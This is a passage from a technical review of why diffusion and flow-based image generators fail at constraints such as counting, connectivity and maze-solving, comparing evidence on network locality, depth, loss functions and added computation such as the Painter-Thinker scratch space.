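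The main objection to the locality argument is that most current image generators use attention layers. The output of an attention layer at each position is a weighted mix of information from every other position, so a single layer can connect distant parts of the picture. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their local machine with a U-Net that had attention, the median r² fell to 0.77 on 100 images of everyday objects, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. The attention model often appeared to form a coherent object from the patchwork that the local machine produced.

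A network can have access to the whole picture and still fail to coordinate the picture's parts. In the proof by Han and colleagues, the obstacle is that separate neurons handle each patch, and attention removes it. Yet the diffusion transformers they trained, which use attention layers, also missed the exact rules in the sun-and-shadow pictures and similar tasks.

### Steps that depend on earlier steps

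Tracing a route through a maze is serial, because each stretch depends on where the last one ended. A single attention layer can link squares on opposite sides of the maze, but it can't follow a route through a hundred turns.

Theorists study this with graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. In a maze, the points are the open squares, and a link joins two squares if one can step directly between them. A generator that always drew a valid route when one existed could also be used to decide whether two points are connected, because a program can check the drawn route step by step. So any limit on a model's ability to decide connectivity also limits its ability to draw valid routes.

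A transformer, a network made of attention layers, can trace a path using fewer layers than the path has steps, because it can join stretches it has already found. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, analyse a simplified transformer in which each layer can triple the length of the paths found so far. With L layers, it can correctly identify which points are connected in every graph whose diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between connected points, is at most 3^L steps. They also prove that, if its weights are not negative, it must fail on some graph with a diameter one step longer. Trained versions of the simplified model followed the formula, with reliable predictions only for points up to 9 steps apart with two layers and up to 27 with three.

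A network with a fixed number of layers therefore seems bound to fail once the maze is large enough. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives a conditional argument for this that covers transformers in general. Researchers have proved that circuits of bounded depth, whose width grows only moderately with the input, can do whatever a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that such circuits can't decide connectivity.

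Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can decide connectivity if its depth grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for graphs of 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion, so every two extra layers double the size of graph the transformer can handle. About 34 layers would be enough for a 16-by-16 maze, which has 256 cells. These figures come from one construction, so a transformer with fewer layers might also succeed.

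Other ways of adding computation are less efficient in theory. Merrill and Sabharwal prove, again under standard conjectures, that a network of fixed depth would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. If the network instead wrote out intermediate steps, as language models do in a chain of thought, the number of steps would have to grow faster than log n.

Attention makes this slow growth in depth possible. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) contrasts transformers with graph networks that send information only along a graph's links and therefore need a depth that grows as a power of the graph's size. Similarly, if each layer of a convolutional network carries information one pixel further, a signal needs 500 layers to cross 500 pixels, unless the network shrinks the image in between, as a U-Net does.

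By these figures, large transformers in principle have enough layers to solve the mazes in current benchmarks. But a denoiser also has to read the walls from a noisy picture and draw the route, which the proofs don't cover. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

Ye and colleagues show that training can fail to find a general method for deciding which points in a graph are connected. They trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points, in which each pair had an 8% chance of a link. On new graphs of the same kind, the networks got nearly every graph completely right. On two separate chains of ten points they got almost none right, although no path in a chain is longer than nine steps. They also failed on two separate groups of ten points, with every point linked directly to all others in its group. Tuning the training settings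 and adding layers didn't help.

The explanation is that the network learned a shortcut. In a random graph, two points that each have many links are probably connected, so a network can predict well whether points are connected by counting their links. Some training graphs contained paths too long for the network to handle, and on those graphs the shortcut lowered the loss when the correct procedure couldn't. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs within the network's capacity, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the correct procedure. A generator that fails on mazes may therefore have enough layers but have learned a shortcut from its training pictures.

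The strongest reply to the depth argument is that diffusion and flow-matching models call the denoiser repeatedly, each time starting from the previous result. A denoiser with 30 layers that runs for 40 steps applies 1,200 layers in sequence, far more than the theory requires for any maze in these tests. In the Bagel experiment described at the start, faint wrong branches faded over about the first eight steps, which is consistent with the steps helping to find the route.

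A sampler's steps are a poor substitute for a longer calculation. Apart from the prompt and any input picture, only the noisy image passes from one step to the next, so intermediate results survive only if the image can hold them. Training doesn't teach the denoiser to store them, because it is trained on correct pictures blended with noise, never on its own partly denoised images. The number of useful steps is also limited, since later steps do little to improve a route that is already visible by the tenth.

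Bagel drew unjoined stretches of path in mazes larger than its training mazes. One would expect this if information spread inwards from both ends and the calculation stopped too soon, but also if the network had been trained only on short routes. Skierś and colleagues' success on Sudoku with a reasoning loop before each step is better evidence that ordinary sampling supplies too little computation.

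### Landing between valid pictures

A third kind of limit arises because networks learn smooth functions. Valid pictures can form separate groups, with invalid pictures in between. The correct denoiser would change abruptly between groups, but a smooth one changes gradually, so some samples may end up as invalid pictures.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, first demonstrated this with single numbers instead of images. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million numbers. Some fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. Halfway between two clusters, the exact score changes abruptly from a pull towards one to a pull towards the other. The network learned a more gradual change, so samples near the middle could stay there. When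 Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact score, no samples landed in the gaps.

They call the effect mode interpolation, where a mode is one of the clusters. In a test with 25 clusters in a square grid, it occurred only between nearest neighbours.

Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on pictures with three columns. The first column could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half, so no training picture repeated a shape. About 5% of the generated pictures did. They attribute this to interpolation inside the network. On a two-dimensional map of the network's internal activations, pictures with two squares lay between those with a square near the top and those with a square near the bottom. Such maps can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with numbers.

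They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. They labelled about 130 of the hands it generated, and 40 had missing or extra fingers. The photographs had no busy backgrounds or hidden fingers, which are common explanations for malformed hands.

Interpolation could produce wrong counts of sweets in the same way. If two pictures of 37 sweets differ only in the position of one sweet, a blend of them has 36 solid sweets and two faint ones. The final picture has 38 sweets if the last sampling steps sharpen both faint ones, and 36 if they erase both.

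The case for a hard limit is weak, however. The share of samples between the clusters fell when Aithal and colleagues used more training data, moved the clusters further apart or took more sampling steps. This suggests that the network approximates the jump imperfectly and can improve. Under the theorem of Jang and colleagues, a continuous generator must place some outputs where data almost never falls, but the theorem doesn't determine how many, and the test with the exact score suggests that the number can be negligible.

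For samples that ended up in a gap, the denoiser's predicted clean image kept changing at a stage when it had settled for other samples. A filter based on this difference removed 95% of the pictures with repeated shapes and kept 95% of the rest. On hands, it removed 80% of the faulty images and kept 81% of the good ones.

### A bound on hitting small targets

Valid pictures can be hard to hit just because they are rare. Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints*, turn this into a formula. Let μ be the share of all possible layouts that satisfy the constraint, which is the chance that a layout chosen uniformly at random is valid. Let K be the highest ratio, among valid layouts, of the generator's probability density to that of the random choice. Then

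$$\text{success rate}\;\le\;K\times\mu$$

The success rate is the generator's density summed over the valid layouts. At each of them, that density is at most K times the random density, which sums to μ over the same layouts, so the success rate is at most Kμ.

Suppose a random layout has a one-in-a-million chance, μ, of being valid. If K is 1,000, meaning the generator is at most 1,000 times as likely as chance to produce any given valid layout, it succeeds at most 0.1% of the time. A 50% success rate requires a K of at least 500,000.

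A maze is an example of such a target. If the route passes 20 junctions with two ways forward at each, a path that turns at random is right once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about one in a million. Assuming the choices are independent, a model has to choose correctly at each junction about 96.6% of the time to draw the whole route correctly half the time.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea by training a diffusion model to place rectangles inside a box without overlaps. Here μ is roughly the product of the shares of positions that the earlier rectangles leave free for each new one. With ten rectangles, μ is about 0.35 if each has nine-tenths of its positions free, and about one in ten million if each has one-fifth free. The model succeeded in 88.5% of cases when the rectangles filled less than 30% of the box, and in 21% when they filled at least 70%.

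They then added guidance, which pushes each sampling step away from overlaps. The strongest setting raised success on the easy cases to 97% but lowered it on the hard ones to 15.5%. Guidance can raise K but can't change μ. For tangram pieces, which have to touch one another exactly, they estimate that K would have to be about a trillion at a tolerance of 0.01.

The difficulty with this argument is that generators routinely produce realistic pictures, which are also a vanishing share of all possible pictures. Suppose a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels counts as a white sheet if every pixel is in the brightest tenth of the range. The share of images that qualify is 10⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶, yet a model trained on white sheets would draw one almost every time, so its K would be about 10⁴⁰⁹⁶. Even the 21% on hard rectangles implies a large K, at least 210,000 if μ is one in a million.

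A small μ therefore doesn't make a target unreachable. Whether the network can reach it depends on how it can achieve a high K. In the white sheet, the network can make each pixel bright without reference to any other, and the gains multiply across 4,096 pixels. In the maze, each correct turn depends on distant walls, so the network needs the reach and the serial computation to find it. The bound gives how much better than chance a generator has to be, but we need the arguments about locality and depth to tell whether it can be that much better.

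The tangram figure also doesn't carry over directly to pictures made of pixels. Two pieces that must touch exactly leave almost no room for error, whereas a thick fence stays closed even if every pixel changes slightly in brightness. Han and colleagues' exact rules are closer to the tangram case. Of the 8,000 images they generated across the sun-and-shadow task and three others, only one broke the rough version of its rule. Images broke the exact rules much more often, as one would expect of thinner targets. In each task, between 25% and 42% of the images also lacked a required element, which is a counting failure unrelated to thinness.

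### Whether larger models would close the gap

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* that scaling alone cannot give generators the capability they lack. Their survey covers counting, spatial relations and negation (instructions to leave something out). They point out that attention processes all positions in parallel and has no explicit counter, and they report that counting errors grow faster than linearly with the requested number. For combined requirements, they add that satisfying an arbitrary set of spatial constraints is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

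Neither argument is conclusive. A network can count without a dedicated counter, as the perceptron does by adding up sweet detectors. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a request for 37 sweets inside a closed fence is not one of them, since a short drawing program can satisfy it.

The survey's evidence on scale comes from the 2023 report on DALL·E 3 and the 2024 paper on Stable Diffusion 3. Later results have made the stronger version of the claim outdated. Scores on GenEval, which tests small counts and simple arrangements, have risen far above their 2023 level. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 95% after extra training with a reward, with no change to its size or architecture, so such a gain doesn't require a larger model.

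The survey's point about combined requirements has held up better. Vatsa and colleagues argue that models meet several requirements together less often than their success on each one would predict. In their hypothetical example, a model meets each of three requirements 70% of the time. It would meet all three 34% of the time if those successes were independent, but interference between the requirements lowers that to about 20%. Nano Banana Pro showed this kind of shortfall in the LogicVal tests, although the sets of combined prompts were small.

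Vatsa and colleagues also attribute miscounts to the training data, a cause separate from architecture. They estimate that scenes with more than five objects make up less than 2% of the training samples, so a generator gets little training in drawing 37 objects.

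## What happens when only the objective changes

To test whether the training objective causes the failure, researchers can change only the loss and keep the network, the data and the length of training fixed. If the outputs then meet the constraint much more often, the network was capable of this and the old loss was limiting it. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, since the new loss may be badly designed or tuned. An improvement can also be misleading if the new loss makes up for poor training data or if something else changed along with it.

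### Segmentation losses against a strong baseline

Papers that propose a topology-preserving loss usually report that it beats the standard sum of cross-entropy and Dice losses. *TopoMortar* questions these results because the popular datasets have defects that a loss can compensate for without improving connectivity itself. It introduces a cleaner dataset of 420 photographs of brick walls, in which the network has to label the mortar. Each brick is a hole in the mortar, so a break in the joint between two bricks merges two holes and lowers β1.

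They trained the same network, nnU-Net, on 50 of the photographs with eight losses, using ten random seeds per loss. They tested it on 50 photographs of walls like those in training and 300 with shadows, graffiti, other brick colours, a tilted view or objects in the way. The table gives the average Betti errors for three of the losses. The persistence loss is the one Hu and colleagues introduced in 2019.

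| Training | Pieces, familiar walls | Holes, familiar walls | Pieces, unfamiliar walls | Holes, unfamiliar walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and Dice | 3.3 | 2.1 | 197 | 88 |
| Persistence loss | 3.1 | 2.7 | 193 | 99 |
| clDice loss | 1.2 | 1.4 | 81 | 52 |
| Cross-entropy and Dice, recoloured images | 1.9 | 2.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Persistence loss, recoloured images | 2.9 | 3.3 | 85 | 80 |
| clDice loss, recoloured images | 0.6 | 1.0 | 17 | 15 |

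Without recolouring, the clDice loss cut the error in the number of pieces on familiar walls by about two-thirds. The network, the images and the number of training steps were the same, so the network could draw better-connected mortar than it had learned to draw with the ordinary loss. The Dice score was 0.91 with either loss, so it did not reflect the improvement. The persistence loss, which targets pieces and holes more directly, did no better than the ordinary loss on familiar walls, and training with it took 50 hours instead of 2.3.

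The last three rows add random recolouring, which shifts the colours of about half the training images but leaves the objective unchanged. On unfamiliar walls, recolouring improved the ordinary loss's results about as much as switching to clDice did. With recolouring, the ordinary loss also had a lower piece error on familiar walls than five of the six topology losses. Only clDice kept a clear lead, with errors two to four times lower than the ordinary loss in every column. Many of the broken joints therefore came from colours absent from the training images, but clDice fixed some that recolouring did not.

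The amount of training data matters in the same way. With 13 training images from DRIVE, a small set of retinal photographs, the persistence loss reduced the error in pieces from 172 to 68. With 538 from FIVES, a similar set, it reduced the error only from 44 to 43. The clDice loss reduced it by a factor of 2.6 to 2.8 on both. Accurate labels matter too. When the researchers trained on deliberately sloppy masks, clDice had an error in holes of 48 on unfamiliar walls, compared with 19 for the ordinary loss. On CREMI, the fruit-fly brain images, they could make any of the losses look best by choosing the random seed.

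Other comparisons are less favourable to topology losses. *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation* tested several alternatives to the ordinary loss on 13 datasets, including clDice and a persistence loss, and in most cases they did not beat it. Schacht and colleagues compared clDice and a new loss of their own with two versions of the ordinary baseline on four datasets. Their loss gives extra weight to all the pixels around each place where the prediction breaks a connection or adds a false one. The table shows the total Betti error, which adds the errors in pieces and holes.

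| Dataset | Ordinary loss, two versions | clDice loss | New loss, best of three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads from the air | 1.16 and 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| Retinal vessels | 0.53 and 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Brain vessels in 3D | 26.7 and 29.0 | 29.0 | 25.1 |
| Boundary layers in bone, in 3D | 3.24 and 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.02 |

The new loss beats the better baseline by 14% on roads and 25% on retinal vessels. On the two 3D datasets, it gains 6–7%, about the same as the difference between the two ordinary baselines. Taking the best of three weights also slightly inflates the new loss's results.

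Part of the gain also comes from thicker lines. When Schacht and colleagues increased the weight of their loss, it closed more gaps but the Dice score fell, and they attribute most of the fall to thicker predictions. Thicker lines close small gaps even if the network is no better at recognising where a vessel continues.

Choosing the weight of a topological loss term by Dice score can hide a gain in topological accuracy. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on segmenting thin structures, compares losses carefully in most respects. It runs every loss in the same nnU-Net set-up with the same output layer and tunes the weight of each topological term separately. But for most of the losses, it picks the weight with the best Dice score on held-out images, which is the blind selection described earlier. In Schacht and colleagues' results for retinal vessels, the weight with the best Dice score gives a total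 Betti error of 0.45, compared with 0.40 for the weight with the worst Dice score.

A segmentation network can trace a blood vessel that is visible in the photograph, whereas a generator has to invent the path of a fence. Gains in segmentation from changing the loss therefore show that an ordinary loss can leave gaps the network could have closed, but not that a generator's failures have the same cause.

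### A control with the same push and no topology

Chongpermwattanapol and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled trial. They took the method that builds a 3D surface from loose triangles to match photographs and added a persistence term to its objective. They did not change its placement rule, the limit on triangles (700 to 2,000, depending on the shape) or the 2,500 training steps.

The term is computed by sampling points from the current surface and comparing their persistence diagram with that of the true shape. The error measure is the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams, which is the distance between the worst-matched pair of dots when the dots are paired to make that distance as small as possible. In three dimensions, a further Betti number, β2, counts enclosed voids such as the inside of a hollow ball.

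Any extra term pushes the triangles around, and a push might help for reasons unrelated to topology, for example by spreading the triangles more evenly. The control was therefore a term that makes nearby sample points repel one another. It acts on the same points as the persistence term and carries no information about loops or voids. One rule sets the weight λ of either term:

$$\lambda = 0.1 \times \frac{\|\nabla L_{\text{photo}}\|}{\|\nabla L_{\text{extra}}\|}$$

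The double bars denote the size of the gradient, which is the push that a loss gives to the triangles. If the photographic loss has a gradient of size 5 and the extra term has one of size 0.25, then λ is 2 and the weighted extra term pushes one-tenth as hard as the photographic loss. Once weighted, both extra terms start with a push of the same size.

| Shape | Feature measured | Photographs only | With persistence term | With repulsion |
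|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | void | 0.0623 | 0.0156 | 0.1372 |
| Cube | void | 0.0582 | 0.0074 | 0.1346 |
| Torus (a ring-shaped tube) | loops | 0.0424 | 0.0180 | 0.0457 |
| Two spheres | pieces | 0.0065 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |
| Double torus | loops | 0.0264 | 0.0264 | 0.0264 |

The persistence term reduced the error for voids by a factor of 4.0 on the sphere and 7.9 on the cube, and for loops by a factor of 2.3. On the two spheres, it reduced the error by a factor of 9.5, the largest reduction in the table. But the repulsion control did almost exactly as well, so any push that kept the surfaces apart improved the number of pieces. Chongpermwattanapol and colleagues count the two-sphere result as null.

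The control for voids and loops has a weakness, which is that repulsion did damage. It erased the cube's void and one of the torus's loops, and even a gentler version left the sphere worse than using photographs alone. This rules out the idea that any push of that size would help, but a milder term without topology, such as one that smooths the surface, might still have matched part of the gain.

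The form of the topological term matters as much as its presence. Without the recruitment step described earlier, the error for the torus rose to 0.0411, almost as high as with photographs alone, because one of the two loops was too faint for the usual pairing throughout training. Someone who tested only the standard persistence loss would have wrongly concluded that the objective was not the cause of the failure on loops.

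They repeated the comparison on eight more shapes, including a cow, a horse and a cooking pot. The error fell by a factor of 4.9 on average for the five shapes with voids and 1.5 for the three with loops, one of which was already correct. Often the lower error didn't come from correcting a wrong count. On the horse and the pot, photographs alone already gave the correct number of voids, and the term only made the void's size more accurate. The count did improve on a figure-eight surface with four loops, where photographs alone recovered two loops and three runs with the term recovered four, three and four.

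The double torus failure is a capability limitation. Its thin tubes need more triangles than the budget allows, so its error was identical under every objective. A better objective did repair other failures in the study.

The trial fixed the number of triangles but not the computing time. The persistence term adds about 46 seconds to a run that otherwise takes 33–41 seconds. All the shapes were synthetic, and the term needed the correct diagram in advance. The method uses no trained network, so the results are only indirect evidence about image generators.

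### Diffusion models with a topological term

In *TopoDiffusionNet*, Gupta, Samaras and Chen (2024) ran the closest equivalent experiment for image generators. They fine-tuned a diffusion model, pretrained on photographs of bedrooms, to draw black-and-white masks with a requested number of pieces or holes, from 1 to 10. One version used only the ordinary denoising loss, and the other added a persistence term. Both had the same starting weights and training settings and received the requested number as an input. A second generator, ControlNet, can then produce a realistic picture that follows the mask.

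The term works on the denoiser's prediction of the clean image. If the request is for c pieces, it strengthens the c most persistent pieces in the prediction and suppresses the rest, much as Clough and colleagues' loss does in segmentation. The table shows how often each version drew the requested number of pieces.

| Type of mask | Constraint | Denoising loss only | With persistence term |
|---|---|---|---|
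| Simple shapes | pieces | 75% | 95% |
| Animals | pieces | 67% | 86% |
| Borders between neurons | holes | 54% | 78% |

The masks were also slightly more realistic by FID. The gain in correct counts is good evidence for objective misspecification, because the same network drew the right number much more often once the loss penalized wrong counts. Its size on these masks also partly addresses the earlier concern that, at high noise, the correct prediction is a blur that a persistence term may count as broken.

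The same term did much less for a weaker model. Gupta and colleagues added it to a conditional variational autoencoder, an older type of generator that compresses each picture into a short code and then redraws the picture from it. On simple shapes, accuracy rose from 31% to 38%. The term removed about four-fifths of the diffusion model's failures but only a tenth of the autoencoder's. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the short code, which loses information about where things are. A better objective therefore helps only if the model can already come close to meeting the constraint.

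Accuracy fell for both diffusion versions when the request was above five, and the training set contained 520 masks with one animal but only 27 with ten. Gupta and colleagues say that the method needs at least a few examples of each number and may not extend to numbers outside the training data. The term also controls only Betti numbers. When they asked for two pieces and two holes, hoping for one ring inside another, some masks had nested rings and others had the same counts in a different arrangement. Betti numbers alone would therefore not be enough for a prompt that asks for a sheep inside a fence. The term also relies on a mask, where it is obvious which pixels belong to an object. In a photograph, the program would first have to find the sweets or the fence.

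*PFlow-T* reports a much larger gap between two generators, but the comparison is less informative. When asked for two holes, its model usually drew them and the conventional diffusion model never did. When asked for one hole, its model succeeded 96.0% of the time and the diffusion model 3.2%. Both networks had about 600,000 weights and were trained on the same 6,000 images.

The two models differed in their noising process, their starting picture and what they predicted. PFlow-T's network predicted the clean digit, while the conventional one predicted the noise over 200 steps, guided by 64 numbers that summarise a persistence diagram.

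Gupta and colleagues' results count against *PFlow-T*'s suggestion that Gaussian noise itself limits how well a network can follow a request for holes. Their plain diffusion model used ordinary noise and loss, and still drew neuron borders with the requested number of holes 54% of the time, for requests of up to ten. The conventional model in *PFlow-T* more likely failed because it was small and briefly trained. *PFlow-T* also reports only one training run per model, since its five random seeds changed the test images and the noise but not the weights.

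When PFlow-T fails on two holes, the loops of an 8 usually merge into one. The paper suggests that the network may be too small to keep them apart, which would be a capability limitation, but no larger network was trained to test this.

### Rewarding correct counts and positions

The Flow-GRPO experiments of Liu and colleagues, which gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium extra training with a reward, come closest to current text-to-image systems.

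For each prompt, the model generates a group of images. A program based on an object detector scores each image, and training makes the steps that led to the better images more likely. For this to work, each sampling step must have some randomness. Liu and colleagues add a little fresh noise at every step and correct the direction of travel so that, before any reward training, the model would still produce the same range of images. They score each image relative to its group:

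$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here R is the list of rewards in the group, and R_i is the reward of image i. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes and the images contain 4, 4, 3 and 2. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the relative scores are 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51.

This comparison partly offsets the insensitivity of the counting reward, which gives a picture with 36 of 37 sweets 97% of the full amount. If one image in a group has 37 sweets and three have 36, their relative scores are 1.73 and −0.58, so the exact image stands out. But if the images have 20, 30, 36 and 37 sweets, the last two score 0.78 and 0.92, so the exact count is strongly favoured only once the model is already close.

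The table shows the share of correct images on GenEval. It includes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a bigger model from the same family that did not get the reward training.

| Type of prompt | Medium | Large | Medium after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 24% | 34% | 99% |
| Matching colours to the right objects | 52% | 47% | 86% |
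| All prompts | 63% | 71% | 95% |

The larger model was 8 percentage points better overall, and the reward added 32 points. The Medium network evidently had enough capability to handle small counts and simple positions, but ordinary training had not brought it out.

The detector doesn't measure how good the picture looks, so training on its reward can lower image quality without lowering the reward. To keep the trained model close to the original, Liu and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows with the difference between the two models' predicted velocities at each step. They measured the side effects of training on a separate set of varied prompts.

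| Measure | Original model | Reward, no penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, all prompts | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| Image quality (DeQA) | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Predicted human preference (ImageReward) | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |

The model reached the same GenEval score with or without the penalty, but its pictures got much worse without it. With the penalty, quality stayed almost the same and predicted preference rose, although training took longer. When the reward was a model of human taste, the model trained without the penalty produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise.

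The experiment changed more than the objective. The extra training prompts came from GenEval's own templates, with most of the weight on positions and counts. Unlike training with the denoising loss, the new training also used images the model had generated itself, so the model could learn to correct its own errors. Liu and colleagues' method did much better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning and other ways of using a reward, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

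The same detector gave the reward during training and scored the test, so part of the gain may come from images that suit the detector. On T2I-CompBench++, another benchmark with different objects and relationships, the score for positions rose from 0.29 to 0.54, but the score for object counts rose only from 0.59 to 0.68.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the gains extended to new objects and numbers. When they trained the model on 60 types of object and tested it on 20 others, counting accuracy rose from 53% to 86%, so the gain was not tied to particular objects. When they trained it on prompts for two, three or four objects and tested it on five or six, accuracy rose from 13% to 48%, a large improvement, but the model still failed more than half the time. The reward may have to cover each number, in which case the objective is still at fault. Or the network may have learned to draw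 a few small groups without learning to count, in which case rewarding larger numbers would help less and less.

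## What happens when only the model's computation changes

The opposite test keeps the ordinary reconstruction loss and gives the model more computation before it outputs pixels. If the outputs then meet the constraint, the loss was sufficient for learning it, and the original model had too little computation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the extra computation might be of the wrong kind or badly connected to the rest of the model.

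### A diffusion model with a scratch space

Skierś and colleagues ran the most complete test of this kind on pictures. Their system, Painter-Thinker, solved the Sudoku images described at the start. They trained the Painter, an ordinary diffusion model, on the puzzle pictures and froze it. They then trained the Thinker, a transformer with only two layers, to steer the Painter. The Thinker learned from the same squared-error loss as the Painter, without a solver, a checker or the digits as symbols.

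At each denoising step, a small network converts the noisy image and the unsolved puzzle into a grid of tokens. For each token, the Thinker keeps two lists of numbers, a current answer and a scratch space. In each cycle, it updates the scratch space six times and then the answer once. It runs 16 rounds of three cycles each. Adapters, which are added connections, then use the answer to adjust the Painter's internal values, and the Painter predicts the clean image. Both lists start over at the next denoising step.

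Every update passes through both layers, so the number of layers in sequence at one denoising step is

$$2 \times (6+1) \times 3 \times 16 = 672$$

although the Thinker has the weights of only two. The scratch space never becomes part of the image, so it can hold a wrong guess without leaving a mark on the picture.

The Sudoku pictures use handwritten digits. Hard puzzles reveal between 0 and 26 of the 81 digits and usually have many solutions, while extreme puzzles reveal about 18 and have exactly one solution. The maze and queens puzzles come from AMAZE, where a solution is exact if it covers the whole correct answer and nothing else. In the scene task, a model places three to ten solid objects so that they satisfy relations such as "left of" and "behind".

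| Task | Ordinary diffusion model | Painter-Thinker | Weights, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku, solved | 8.3% | 92.5% | 82 against 10 |
| Extreme Sudoku, solved | 2.9% | 71.2% | 82 against 10 |
| Mazes, exact | 19.0% | 75.1% | 63 against 10 |
| Queens, exact | 90.9% | 100% | 63 against 10 |
| Scenes, relations satisfied | 68.8% | 89.4% | 236 against 122 |

Three training runs on extreme Sudoku gave 69.8%, 70.8% and 71.2%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The ordinary model had learned part of the rule, since its predicted grids went from about 27 broken Sudoku constraints at the start of sampling to about 10.6 at the end. Painter-Thinker's grids ended with fewer than 1.5.

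### More weights or more loops

Larger diffusion models did not close the gap. Skierś and colleagues tried ordinary models with 20, 80 and 200 million weights on extreme Sudoku, and all of them solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles. Extra denoising steps made no difference. On the scenes, enlarging the model from 101 to 236 million weights raised the share of satisfied relations from 62.3% to 68.8%, while adding a Thinker of 20 million weights to a Painter of 102 million raised it to 89.4%. These models are small next to commercial image generators, so the comparison doesn't show what happens at that scale.

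The cleanest comparison keeps a trained Painter-Thinker as it is and changes only how often the Thinker loops.

| Layers in sequence at each denoising step | Extreme puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 0% |
| 42 | 32.8% |
| 42, with the Thinker's lists carried over between steps | 56.1% |
| 672 | 71.2% |

The weights and the loss are the same in every row, so the gain comes from the looping, not from having a second network. The rows with few rounds may understate what a short loop can do, since Skierś and colleagues trained the Thinker to run for many. Carrying the lists over adds 23 percentage points without adding any layers, which suggests that an ordinary diffusion model loses a lot by passing only the noisy image from one step to the next.

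How the two networks are connected also matters. When Skierś and colleagues fed the Thinker's output to the Painter as extra image channels instead of through adapters, accuracy on extreme Sudoku fell to 37.5%. Replacing the denoiser with a looping network, so that one network had to both solve the puzzle and draw the solution, helped only marginally.

Most of the benefit comes early in sampling. Stopping the Thinker halfway through and reusing its last output gave 72.5%, slightly better than running it throughout. Concentrating a fixed number of loops around the 70% mark lowered the result by up to 11.3 points compared with spreading them evenly.

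### Larger puzzles and circular mazes

If the depth argument is correct and the ordinary model lacks serial computation, its disadvantage should grow with puzzle size. On hexagonal mazes, both models solved the smallest puzzles. The ordinary model's pass score fell below 50% on mazes more than 11 cells wide, while Painter-Thinker's stayed above 50% up to the largest size, 16. Square and triangular mazes showed the same pattern. In the scene task, the two models scored nearly the same with three objects, but with ten objects Painter-Thinker satisfied 85.2% of the relations and the ordinary model 62.0%.

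Circular mazes are the exception. Both models got much worse as these mazes grew, and Painter-Thinker was ahead only up to size 11. Zhou and colleagues' Bagel models also had difficulty with them, passing at most 29% of circular mazes and 68% of hexagonal ones after training on mazes of the same shape, eight cells wide. Painter-Thinker may have struggled because its grid of 12 by 12 square patches fits rings of corridors poorly. But a grid of that size doesn't match Sudoku's nine-by-nine board either, and there it lowered performance by only about two points.

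Skierś and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned version of Bagel, which has 14 billion weights. Its average pass score on mazes was 87.2%, while Zhou and colleagues report 11.5%. The scores probably differ because Zhou and colleagues trained Bagel only on mazes three cells wide for their test, and also because the 87.2% includes credit for partly correct drawings. Bagel solved 43.4% of the mazes by the exact standard.

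Bagel's result is evidence against the view that ordinary training can't produce a model that finds routes. Its drawings covered 99.99% of the correct route on average, compared with 92.3% for Painter-Thinker. Bagel's drawings usually failed the exact test because faint traces of other routes remained around the right one. Skierś and colleagues interpret the traces as routes that the model tried and could not fully erase, since it can store them only in the image. That is consistent with a missing scratch space, but it also means that a very large model without one can find routes through mazes up to 16 cells wide, and mostly fails to erase the traces afterwards.

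### Mistakes planted in a correct solution

Skierś and colleagues also tested how each model corrects errors. They took the solution of an extreme puzzle, changed some digits, added the amount of noise for a chosen point in sampling, and let each model finish the picture. Some of the changed digits were visibly wrong because they repeated a digit in the same row, column or box. Others caused no repeats but differed from the puzzle's only solution, so a model had to work out that they were wrong.

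The table covers these hidden mistakes. It shows the percentage of altered cells that returned to the correct digit.

| Sampling already done | Ordinary model, 1 wrong cell | Painter-Thinker, 1 wrong cell | Ordinary model, 32 wrong cells | Painter-Thinker, 32 wrong cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.4 | 94.5 | 45.9 | 91.5 |
| 30% | 89.0 | 97.7 | 42.8 | 90.8 |
| 50% | 95.3 | 92.2 | 39.6 | 69.4 |
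| 70% | 76.8 | 43.2 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| 90% | 7.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The ordinary model repairs a single wrong digit well in the middle of sampling, and from the halfway point it does this better than Painter-Thinker. It does badly when many digits are wrong, because the rest of the picture then gives it little reliable context. Its repairs also disturb other cells. With 32 visible mistakes 30% of the way through sampling, it restored 58.8% of the altered cells but produced a valid grid 7.0% of the time. Painter-Thinker restored 97.7% and produced a valid grid 74.7% of the time.

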